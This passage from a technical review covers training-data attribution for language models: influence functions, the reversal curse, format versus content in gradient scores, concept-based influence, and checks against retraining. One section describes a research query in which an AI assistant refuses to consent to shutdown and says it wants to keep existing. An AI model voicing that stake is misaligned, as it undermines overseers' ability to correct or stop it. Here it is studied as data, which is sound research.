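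Grosse and colleagues wrote their own texts for two invented facts. The query for the first fact was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". The query for the second was a statement that gleem, an imaginary substance, consists of hydrogenium and oxium. They edited the texts in six ways.

| Edit to the text about Zorald Pfaff | Influence score |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the name after the rest | Stays high |
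| Name removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Replaced by irrelevant text | Near zero |
| Order reversed, so that the name comes first | Much lower, but above zero |
| Order reversed and the rest of the relation removed | About the same as with the order reversed |

The texts about gleem showed the same pattern, with "hydrogenium and oxium" in place of the name. Two facts are a small sample, but similar texts about real facts gave much the same results.

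Word matching cannot explain these results. A text that describes the presidency but omits the name shares most of its words with the query, so BM25 would rank it high, yet its influence score is near zero. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" contains the same words as the query, so BM25, which ignores word order, would score it as highly as the original sentence.

### The name without the relation

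The last group of edits shows that the model does not learn even a weaker version of the fact from the reversed sentence, although that sentence still has a positive score. A short derivation shows why.

Let R be the words about the presidency and N the name, and let S be the score for the Astrobia query. Because the training text's gradient is a sum over tokens, and each term depends only on the text up to that token, the score splits into two parts:

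S(R, then N) = S(R) + S(N given R)

S(N, then R) = S(N) + S(R given N)

Removing the name from the forward text leaves S(R), which is near zero, so almost all of that text's score must come from S(N given R), the part for predicting the name after the words about the presidency. Removing the relation from the reversed text leaves S(N) and hardly changes the score, so S(R given N) must be near zero too. To first order, learning to continue "Zorald Pfaff was" with the right office does not help the model name the first President of Astrobia. The reversed sentence helps only by making the name more probable in general.

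Without this control, a reader could not tell a weak association from none. The Volkswagen experiment had no such control. Lam and colleagues could have gotten a similar baseline for their mismatched pairs by pairing the English sentence with an empty source.

### English before Mandarin

A translation test gave a similar result. The query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 highest-scoring training texts had English sentences followed by Mandarin translations. When Grosse and colleagues swapped the two languages in these texts, the scores fell "by at least an order of magnitude", and some of the remaining score may have been noise. They found the same trend in models of different sizes.

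The printed example shows a smaller drop. It is adapted from one of the top texts and contains five sentences about a singer, with translations.

| Version of the text | Influence score |
|---|---|
| Each English sentence before its Mandarin translation | 0.116 |
| Each Mandarin sentence before its English translation | 0.030 |
| Mandarin sentences only | 0.020 |

Swapping the languages cuts the score to about a quarter, a much smaller drop than the tenfold one reported for the whole set. The Mandarin-only version helps explain the difference because it estimates how much of the score comes from Mandarin text in general. Above that baseline, the English sentences add 0.096 when they come first and 0.010 when they come second, close to a tenfold drop. But the paper's tenfold figure refers to the full scores, so the drop in this example is still smaller than in the set as a whole.

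The example's sentences alternate between Mandarin and English, so even in the swapped version, every Mandarin sentence after the first follows English text. But that text is the translation of the previous Mandarin sentence. The high score therefore seems to require each Mandarin sentence to follow its own English translation, not just any English text.

### Lower and upper layers

Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which the model processes "The first President of the United States was" from the bottom layers upwards, building more and more abstract representations, and then has to work out the next words, "George Washington", in the top layers. To answer the query, it needs the description in its lower layers and the name in its upper layers.

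If the training sentence reverses the order and begins with "George Washington", the model processes the name in its lower layers and predicts the description in its upper layers. A training step on this sentence changes how the lower layers represent the name and how the upper layers produce the description, but answering the query requires neither. Because the layers have separate weights, what one layer learns does not automatically carry over to another.

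This fits their finding that upper and lower layers tend to retrieve texts with matching wording, but they offer it as a hypothesis. They could have tested it by splitting the scores of the forward and reversed texts by layer, but they report no such split for the invented facts.

They also warn that the experiments concern influence functions, not the full course of training. The scores are local to the final weights, and the Gauss-Newton matrix treats the model's outputs as a linear function of those weights, so the scores cannot capture learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. A model might still learn to generalise across word orders this way.

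### The reversal curse

At about the same time, Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested the question by training models in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the training data, the name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. A third set of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, making 3,600 short documents.

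They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these documents and tested them with new prompts. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, gave these percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Changing the training settings, switching to Llama-7B, and using 40,000 documents instead of 3,600 all failed to help with the reverse order. However, when the prompt included the original sentence, the GPT-3 models reversed it almost every time, so they could evidently carry out the reversal but had not applied it to what they learned in training.

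A model might have learned a weak reverse connection without getting the answer exactly right. To check this, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the correct name and another name, given the description. Both names had appeared in training, so this comparison cancels any general increase in their probability, much as the name-only text does for the Astrobia scores. They trained models of four sizes with three random seeds each and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the correct name was slightly less probable than the other.

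The influence formula is symmetric, so if learning to produce the name from the description does not help with producing the description from the name, learning the second should not help with the first. Real training may not follow this prediction. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) reports that influence between pairs of examples in fine-tuned large language models is generally asymmetric. The asymmetries did not follow logic or causality, but they suggest that a linear approximation misses part of what happens in fine-tuning.

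The attribution method gives very different scores to the two Astrobia sentences, although they have the same words and the same meaning. The fine-tuning results suggest that this difference is not a fault in the method, because the models learned next to nothing about the reverse question. An odd response to an edit may therefore accurately reflect the model. A method that scored both sentences equally, as a reasonable tester might expect, would have forecast the fine-tuning results less accurately.

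The fine-tuning results agree with the overall pattern of the influence scores but don't confirm the size of any score. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on short, artificial documents, whereas the influence scores concern additions to the pretraining data of private models. Neither group trained a model on the Astrobia sentences. The influence scores cover only the feed-forward layers, so they might have missed a connection stored elsewhere. The fine-tuning addresses this limitation because Llama-7B also failed in the reverse direction when all of its weights were trainable.

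Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in knowledge that models already had. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the child only 33% of the time, even though it had supplied all of these parents' names. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data.

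### When models learn both directions

The reversal curse depends on how the model is trained. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned the language model GLM on sentences about the invented celebrities that put the name first. When they trained it to predict the next token, it answered none of the reverse questions correctly. When they trained it to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, the 2-billion-parameter version answered 88% of them correctly and the 10-billion-parameter version 74%.

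They also ran a small translation test relevant to the Mandarin result. They trained Llama-7B on 100 Chinese terms followed by their English translations, then tested it from English to Chinese. Accuracy was 51% before training, 63% after ordinary next-token training and 69% after a version of blank-filling. The rise from 51% to 63% does not necessarily contradict the low scores for reversed translations, because the model already knew many of the terms and training may only have made the Chinese words more probable or taught it the format. Training on the Chinese terms alone would have helped to separate these explanations.

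Reversing a sentence can require changing its words as well as their order. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two sides of "A is B" does not always give a valid statement. A low score for a reversed text could therefore mean that the model has not learned how the two relations correspond.

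In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by training small GPT-style models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the training data included the statement that A was the father of B but never that B was the son of A. Under suitable training conditions, the models answered B more than 95% of the time when asked who the son of A was. This question requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question put B first. Training on both orders reduced this problem, and it did not occur in a diffusion language model, which does not have to write from left to right. The models had learned the inverse relation, so the failures were mainly due to word order.

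Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked more closely at what training has to include. They compared two methods. The first trains the model to restore hidden words in a sentence from the context on both sides. The second places a copy of the sentence with hidden words before the complete sentence, then uses ordinary next-token prediction on the complete one. If the copy hides the first name, the model sees the second name before it has to predict the first. Many training facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared only forwards.

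| Type of fact | Restoring hidden words | Copy with hidden words first | Either method, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract relations, models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The numbers are accuracies on reverse questions. Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero, and so did both methods when they never hid the first entity. In terms of the split above, hiding the first entity adds the missing term to the loss, which trains the model to predict the first half of the fact from the second, as reverse questions require.

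The models that succeeded still seemed to store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal states from which a model answers a forward question and its reverse remained far apart. With the copied-sentence method, a linear classifier could not distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. This is consistent with an update to one direction leaving the other unchanged, but it does not show that the two are stored in lower and upper layers. They may also have a nonlinear connection.

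Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used next-token training to get a model to answer some reversed questions without showing it any reversed facts. They fine-tuned a Llama model of about a billion parameters on 100 invented married couples. When they trained it only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob", it gave almost no correct answers to questions such as who Bob's wife is. Adding statements that contain no new information (the name of Bob is Bob, and the wife of Alice's husband is Alice) raised accuracy to about 50%.

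When the additions used the simpler wording "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse relation. Repeating each forward fact six times helped, as did moderate weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy was nearly 100% for names of one number token but only 10% for names of three tokens. The models also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that Bob's wife was Bob.

Ma and colleagues use a proof for a simplified one-layer Transformer to explain why the additions can work. Among the weights that fit the training data, gradient descent favours a solution that is simple in a particular mathematical sense. With forward facts alone, that solution gives every candidate for Bob's wife the same score. Adding the identity statements changes which solution is simplest, and the new one gives Alice the highest score. This effect depends on the whole training set and on where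 training ends. An influence score for one forward sentence, computed in a model trained without the additions, could therefore easily miss it. Grosse and colleagues warned about this kind of learning.

More recent large models still have a milder form of the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the entity that came second in the article, and reverse questions asked for the first. The models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. Letting them reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, and it helped most with difficult cases such as reverse questions.

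The multiple-choice result suggests that the score of a reversed text also depends on how the query is written. A list of options puts the correct name in the prompt, so the model can go from the name to the description, as it learned to do. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" might therefore have a high influence score for a multiple-choice question about Astrobia, even though the relation it states adds nothing to the score when the model has to produce the name. Neither Calderon and colleagues nor Grosse and colleagues tested this, but a test would need only a new query and the same six groups of edits.

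## Content or format: what the scores follow, 2022 to 2026

Researchers disagree about what makes two examples' gradients align. Some think gradient-based scores find training examples that teach the same fact or skill as the query, while others think they mostly find examples with the same words, kind of answer or layout. Ordinary data cannot settle the question because content and format tend to occur together. For example, tests of factual knowledge are usually multiple-choice, so a score that tracks knowledge and one that tracks the multiple-choice format would pick the same examples.

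### Fact tracing and saturation

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a language model a particular fact. They took Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state, blanked out the subject or object of a fact, and fine-tuned the language model mT5 to fill in the blanks. The queries were short template sentences about the same facts, also with a blank.

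For each query, they scored every sentence that states the fact, along with the 100 best BM25 matches, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. The measure below is the mean reciprocal rank times 100. It is 100 if a correct sentence always comes first and 50 if the first correct sentence is always second.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Any example with the same answer | 14.50 | 36.47 |
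| BM25 | 77.55 | 87.69 |
| Cosine of internal states | 64.29 | 99.58 |
| TracIn, with cosines | 62.38 | 100.00 |

BM25 did best on real facts, even without tuning. The TracIn figure comes from pretraining checkpoints, and with fine-tuning checkpoints it was only 48.56.

Akyürek and colleagues attribute much of this to saturation. If the model already gives the right answer with near certainty before fine-tuning, the query's loss and gradient are close to zero. TracIn then has almost no drop in loss to attribute to training examples. Cosine similarity rescales the gradient to unit length, but its direction depends on whatever small errors remain. Saturation was likely here because mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia.

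They therefore invented facts about 5,000 numbered entities. Each entity had four spellings, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", so that a query and a sentence about the same fact often shared few words. TracIn now ranked a correct sentence first for every query, and 99.5% of its top ten were correct, compared with 52.0% for BM25.

This does not show how much of the earlier failure was due to saturation. The invented facts were new to the model, but their wording also put BM25 at a disadvantage, and the task was easier overall, since even picking examples by their answer worked better. The results for real facts already excluded the clearest cases of saturation, because they cover only queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Akyürek and colleagues reply that the model may nearly have known some of those answers, and that similar sentences in the pretraining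 data may have spread the influence over many examples.

The labels are also a problem because they mark the sentences that state a fact, not necessarily those that taught it to the model. If mT5 learned a fact in pretraining, a low score for a fine-tuning sentence that states it may be correct, but it counts as an error in this test.

In one experiment, adding a single token, the end-of-sequence symbol, to the targets lowered TracIn's score by about 25 points with the pretrained model and raised it by 5.5 points (± 4.6) with the fine-tuned one. mT5 had learned in pretraining to fill several blanks in one output, so the pretrained model was presumably unlikely to stop after the first answer. The symbol would then account for much of the gradient, as the exclamation mark did in the Volkswagen example.

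### Paraphrased queries and moved blanks

In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested how much BM25's success depended on wording. They ran 100 of the real-fact queries against a pool of 10,000 sentences, first with the original wording and then reworded by an automatic paraphraser. BM25's first result was correct 83% of the time with the original wording and 62% with the new wording. Precision in its top ten fell from 66% to 48%.

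The queries' template wording had evidently helped BM25. But Chen and colleagues give no TracIn results for the paraphrased queries, so the test does not show that gradient-based attribution is less affected by rewording than BM25. Even with the original wording, TracIn's first result was correct only 19% of the time.

BM25 also handles changed details poorly. For the statement that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, its second result put the figure at over 95 million. The two texts share most of their words, and BM25 cannot account for the number's greater importance.

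TracIn's errors had a different pattern. One query was "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___", with the answer "Maryland". TracIn's first result was a relevant sentence about the 2010 Comptroller election, with "Maryland" blanked out. The second was an unrelated list of states in which something is found, also with "Maryland" blanked out. TracIn also missed sentences that supported a query but had a different word blanked out.

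Moving the blank leaves the sentence's words unchanged but changes which belong to the source and which to the target. The list of states, like the mismatched Volkswagen pairs, shares only its target with the query. The missed sentences resemble the reversed facts about Astrobia. Learning to fill in "Comptroller" when the sentence mentions Maryland may not help the model produce "Maryland". If so, a low score is accurate. Chen and colleagues still count it as a failure because they are looking for sentences that provide evidence rather than sentences that influenced the model.

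Their own method uses GPT-4 to check whether each sentence supports the query. It reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. But it never uses the model that learned the facts, so it would return the same sentences for any model trained on the same data.

### The case that gradients follow skills

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that scores follow content. It presents a method for choosing data for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Given a few examples of a target task, the method selects the 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples whose gradients align best with those of the target examples. It measures alignment with a TracIn-style cosine, adjusted for the Adam optimiser. The table gives test results for Llama-2-7B after training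 on 5% of the pool.

| Target task | Random choice | BM25 | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 46.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| TyDiQA (finding answers in passages, nine languages) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 38.9 | 39.8 | 41.5 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that need the same kind of reasoning. They illustrate this with a Bengali passage and a question about when Bengal was divided (the answer is 1905). BM25 selected a missing-word exercise in Bengali, and a method based on the model's internal states selected a Bengali hate-speech task. LESS selected an English passage with a question about when researchers showed that a quantum computer was possible (the answer is 1998).

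The two texts in this example are in different scripts, so shared words can't explain the match, but format could, because both texts consist of a passage, a question and a year as the answer.

The lengths of the selected examples also suggest that format matters. They averaged 15.1 for MMLU, where the answer is a letter; 44.4 for TyDiQA, where it is a short phrase; and 101.2 for BBH, where it includes the reasoning. Random examples averaged 105.4. Gradient size cannot explain these differences, because LESS uses cosines to avoid the higher scores that dot products gave short answers.

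### Five benchmarks in seven formats

In September 2026, *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* reported an experiment that varies task and answer format separately. The researchers took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school arithmetic, science questions and predicting a program's output. They rewrote the questions of each one in seven answer formats, which they grouped into three classes:

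- **Judgement:** True/False or Yes/No.
- **Choice of four options:** labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d.
- **Structured text:** JSON, a notation for data, as in {"answer": "Paris"}.

This produced 35 datasets. The researchers took 64 examples from each and computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the embedding and output matrices to keep shared answer tokens from driving the similarity, and compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products. The raw similarity of datasets A and B is the average over all pairs of examples:

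ĉ(A, B) = average of cos(g, g′), for all gradients g from A and g′ from B

This average is hard to compare across datasets because some have noisier gradients than others. To correct for that, the researchers assume that each gradient, scaled to length 1, consists of a direction μ_A common to the dataset and independent noise η:

g = √c_A μ_A + √(1 − c_A) η

Under this assumption, c_A is the average cosine between different examples from A, which can be measured. The noise cancels out when averaging over pairs from two datasets, leaving √(c_A c_B) cos(μ_A, μ_B). Dividing by the square root gives the cosine between the two common directions:

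c̃(A, B) = ĉ(A, B) / √(c_A c_B)

For example, if the average cosine is 0.25 within A and 0.16 within B, a raw similarity of 0.08 between them becomes 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

The corrected cosine between datasets was about 0.4 if they shared a format class but not a benchmark, and about 0.0 if they shared a benchmark but not a format class. It averaged −0.001 for datasets that shared neither, and the researchers treat anything within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. By this measure, an arithmetic question with options A–D was much more like a science question with options 1–4 than like an arithmetic question answered with True or False.

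These averages cover eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the pattern held in each model. It also held at ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, at ten checkpoints of another model, Pythia, and at each stage of OLMo's later fine-tuning.

Leaving out the output matrix does not completely remove the effect of shared answer tokens. The error at the answer reaches the rest of the network through that matrix, so two examples with the answer "B" still produce similar signals in the layers below. Formats with different labels, such as A–D and W–Z, are better evidence because they align without sharing any labels.

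### Tasks, facts and single examples

The experiment is strong evidence against treating alignment between datasets as a sign that they share a task. It provides less evidence about individual facts, because the noise term η contains everything specific to one question, including the fact it asks about. Comparing two versions of a benchmark involves 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of examples. If both versions use the same 64 questions, only one pair in 64 matches a question with itself in another format. These matching pairs could have clearly positive cosines and hardly affect the average. An attribution query is usually a single example, so the cosines of the matching pairs would be worth reporting separately.

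Averaging over the dataset may also favour format. A question with the answer "True" pushes the model towards "True", and one with the answer "False" pushes it towards "False". If both answers are about equally common, these opposing pushes largely cancel out, but the shared push towards answering with one of those two words remains. The same applies to option labels. Separating the examples by correct answer would show how much this contributes, but the researchers don't do this.

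Changing the format can also change the skill involved. Judging whether a proposed answer is true differs from choosing among four answers, and both differ from recalling an answer without help. Xia and colleagues could reasonably reply that choosing among options is part of what MMLU tests, and that a method for improving MMLU scores should target it.

The researchers partly concede this point. They note that data in the right format often improves benchmark results, so they don't dispute the gains that LESS achieved, only what the gradients mean. They also acknowledge that they tested only English question-answering, chose the format classes themselves and had only one format in the structured class.

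### The formats that LESS selected

The researchers also examined the data that Xia and colleagues published, which contains 13,533 selected examples per target. They labelled the answer formats with simple rules, which agreed with a human reader on 27 of 30 examples. The third column below is a format's share of the selection divided by its share of the pool, and the last column is the product of the two columns before it.

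| Target and its format | Share of pool | Over-selection | Approximate share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH, written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDiQA, short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

LESS clearly favoured each target's own format, but the factor was largest for the rarest format. Only about 3% of the examples selected for MMLU had an option letter as the answer. More broadly, the MMLU selection shifted away from long answers, which make up 67.7% of the pool but only about 14% of the selection. The factor for BBH depends on the labelling rules, and falls to 1.7 if every example from a source made up of written-out reasoning counts as that format.

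Format and content are still correlated in this pool, so the counts alone cannot show that LESS chose examples for their format. The controlled experiment makes that explanation more likely. A direct test, which the researchers suggest for future work, would be to rewrite the whole pool in one answer format, select examples again and retrain.

### Rewording the target examples

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* uses smaller edits. The researchers wrote five versions of each target task's examples, with the same questions and answers but different instructions or labels. One version puts "Solve the following math problem" before the question and "Answer:" before the answer. Another uses "Solve the math problem below" and "Solution:". They used each version to select 5% of a training pool, then measured the overlap between each pair of selections as the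 number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one.

| Scores used for selection | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| TracIn | 49.1% | 35.7% |
| One middle layer | 56.4% | 47.0% |

These are averages over five benchmarks. At an overlap of 48%, two selections of equal size share about 65% of their examples, so rewording the instruction replaces about a third of the selection. Two random selections would overlap by less than 3%, so the edit leaves much of the ranking intact. The results for LESS ranged from 69% for BBH on LLaMA to 13% for arithmetic problems on Qwen.

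The instruction affects the gradient only indirectly, as the source does in a translation pair, but it still changes many selections. But overlap may exaggerate the change in the scores, because an example just above the 5% cutoff drops out after even a small fall in its score. The experiment also lacks the opposite edit, which would keep the wording and change the question, so the middle layer may be less sensitive to changes of any kind.

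### Abstract matches in larger models

The best evidence that scores can follow meaning comes from pretrained models. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 training texts all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. One described Anglican churches in the American colonies that had "grown accustomed to existing under their own authority".

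With the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These texts had few tokens in common with the query, but they shared its theme of wanting to go on living.

This does not contradict the format experiment. *Form Over Content* points out that such studies measure the influence of pretraining documents on a model's output, whereas LESS compares fine-tuning examples with one another. A pretraining document such as a novel has no answer format to match. Grosse and colleagues also correct for curvature and score individual texts instead of averaging over datasets. Their evidence is limited, because it consists mainly of selected examples and they could search only part of the pretraining data.

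Scale might also matter. The largest model in the format experiment has 13 billion parameters, a quarter the size of the model that produced the abstract matches. The dominance of format showed no sign of disappearing between 1 and 13 billion parameters, but none of these studies varied content and format separately in a larger model.

### Replacing the query's loss with a concept

If the words of a query's answer attract superficial matches, one remedy is to remove the answer's loss from the score. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with a measure of how strongly a concept is present in the model's internal state. They represent the concept by a vector v, which can come from a linear classifier trained on internal states or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states down into more interpretable features. For a test text x with internal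 state a(x) at a chosen layer, the strength of the concept is

f(x) = v · a(x)

The score of training example z is then

S_v(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

With the minus sign, a positive score forecasts that training on z would strengthen the concept. (The paper prints the formula without it.)

The new score estimates an example's effect on a general trait that many different responses could express, such as sycophancy, rather than on one particular response. It also excludes weights above the chosen layer, because they cannot affect the internal state there and so have zero gradient. This removes the output layer, where matching target words had a strong effect in the translation experiment.

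The test text still matters because ∇f(x) depends on how the model processes it. For the training example, ∇L(z) is still the gradient for predicting every token of the answer, so the answer's length and format can still affect the score.

Kowal and colleagues compare the two scores on a violent answer to a question about revenge, which also mentions identity checks, privacy and speech laws. They grouped the training examples by sparse-autoencoder features. The most influential groups were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking according to the ordinary influence function, and about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime according to the score that uses a vector for "evil".

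They then checked the rankings by retraining. Each of four datasets was half harmless and half harmful, and the harmful half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Retraining Qwen2.5-7B without the highest-scoring examples lowered its "evil" rating, which another language model assigned. On all four datasets, removing examples by concept score lowered it more than removing them by ordinary influence score. The two kinds of score correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, so changing the query's side of the formula altered the rankings considerably.

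The results were less clear on real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, where the aim was to keep the safest examples. Concept scores did slightly worse than ordinary influence scores when very little data was kept, though the difference was within the margin of error, and better when more than 10% was kept. A much simpler method did best: taking the dot product of the concept vector and the training example's internal state. A model trained on the 5% of the data selected this way matched the full dataset's score of 67 for following instructions and had an "evil" rating of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

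That method uses no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept scores and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to prepare the curvature matrix. But it measures only whether an example expresses the concept, and cannot predict whether training on that example would change the model. It sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the harmful examples contain wrong sums but nothing that looks evil.

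None of these experiments tests whether concept scores are less sensitive to format. The harmful and harmless answers within each of the four datasets have much the same format, so a score's sensitivity to format would barely affect how well it separates them. Researchers could test this by writing the same harmful opinions both as full answers and as multiple-choice letters, then comparing their scores for the same concept.

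## Checking scores against retrained models, 2022 to 2026

An influence score predicts how training on a text will change a model's loss on a query, and only a retraining test can show whether that prediction is correct. If training on a text with the right format lowers the loss, a high score for that text is correct, even if its content is unrelated to the query.

Influence function scores agree with retraining results for simple models such as logistic regression, but often disagree for neural networks. Score shifts between edited sentence pairs have the same limits.

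### Five gaps between a score and a retrained model

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trained a range of networks, then retrained each one 20 times, leaving out a different random training example each time. They divided the difference between the forecast and the retrained network into five parts:

1. **Starting point.** The formula describes a small move away from the final weights, but retraining usually starts again from the initial ones. With a strictly convex loss, both end at the same lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and where training ends depends on where it starts.
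2. **Damping.** The constant added to the curvature matrix acts as a penalty on moving away from the final weights. Retraining has no such penalty.
3. **Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its lowest point. Further training then improves the model on all its data, which can hide the effect of one missing example.
4. **Linearisation.** The formula extrapolates along a straight line, so it becomes less accurate as the change gets larger.
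5. **Solver error.** Software only approximates the product of the inverse curvature and the gradient.

The first three parts dominated in every neural network they tested. In a two-layer Transformer language model, unfinished training contributed the most. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question from the one people usually ask. To state that question, they define a substitute for retraining. Starting from the trained weights θˢ, find the weights θ that minimise

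(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z; θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θˢ|²

D measures how far the prediction for training input xᵢ has moved from the trained model's prediction. The first term keeps the other predictions close to what they were, the second removes example z, and the third is the damping, with strength λ, which keeps the weights close to what they were.

For networks trained on handwritten digits, the table gives the correlation between the influence function's predicted change in test loss and the change under each procedure.

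| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the final weights | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, a few extreme cases can change these numbers a lot. For the multilayer perceptron, the rank correlation with retraining from the initial weights was 0.01 instead of −0.55. For LeNet, the rank correlation with the substitute was only 0.52.

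Replacing z with an edited version z′ changes the substitute's second term to (1/n) [L(z′; θ) − L(z; θ)]. The first-order solution is Koh and Liang's replacement formula, with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. The score shift therefore estimates how the trained model would respond to the swap if its other predictions barely changed.

Linearisation error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues deleted more examples at once. The size of an edit here means the share of the training data it affects. Changing one month in thousands of sentence pairs, as Lam and colleagues did when they planted errors, is therefore a much larger edit than rewriting one whole pair in a corpus of a million.

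### Training runs that drift apart

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) are less worried about convexity in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They prove that if the Hessian is invertible and the training loss changes slightly, a new stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) exists near the old one, and the influence formula approximates it. However, retraining is not guaranteed to end at that point.

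TracIn has a related problem. It adds up the effects of separate training steps but leaves out how changing an early step also changes the weights from which every later step starts. Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term, through which the effect of a small change can grow as training continues.

They measured this growth on an image classifier and on BERT trained to classify film reviews. They continued training twice from the same checkpoint, once normally and once with extra weight on 16 examples. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random choices. The distance between the two sets of weights still grew exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, first quickly and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the fitted growth rates were between 30 and 130. At a rate of 100, the distance grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time the summed step sizes rise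 by 0.01.

To see how this affects the scores, they reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the image classifier, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that a score can only predict the effect of a short period of further training. Scores can still be useful within that limit. For each wrong prediction, the researchers took the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test case, and trained the model for up to 50 more steps. On BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. On the image classifier, the success rate was only 2% higher.

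Ordinary retraining adds another source of variation, because a new random seed can change the initial weights and the order of the data. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) encountered this variation in *Small edits, large models*, a study of passages on animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia. They fine-tuned a language model of about a billion parameters on 118 of these passages and 118 other Wikipedia texts. They scored them with MAGIC, which traces influence backwards through the entire training run and so accounts for the later steps that TracIn leaves out.

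With each of five seeds, the ten most influential texts for questions about animal welfare were all volunteer edits. For other questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten were volunteer edits, about as many as expected by chance. The rankings of individual texts varied more between seeds. One restaurant group's passage was in the top ten with four of the seeds, and several others were with only three. Scores from a single run may therefore be reliable for a type of text but not for an individual text.

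### Removing a pattern or a fact

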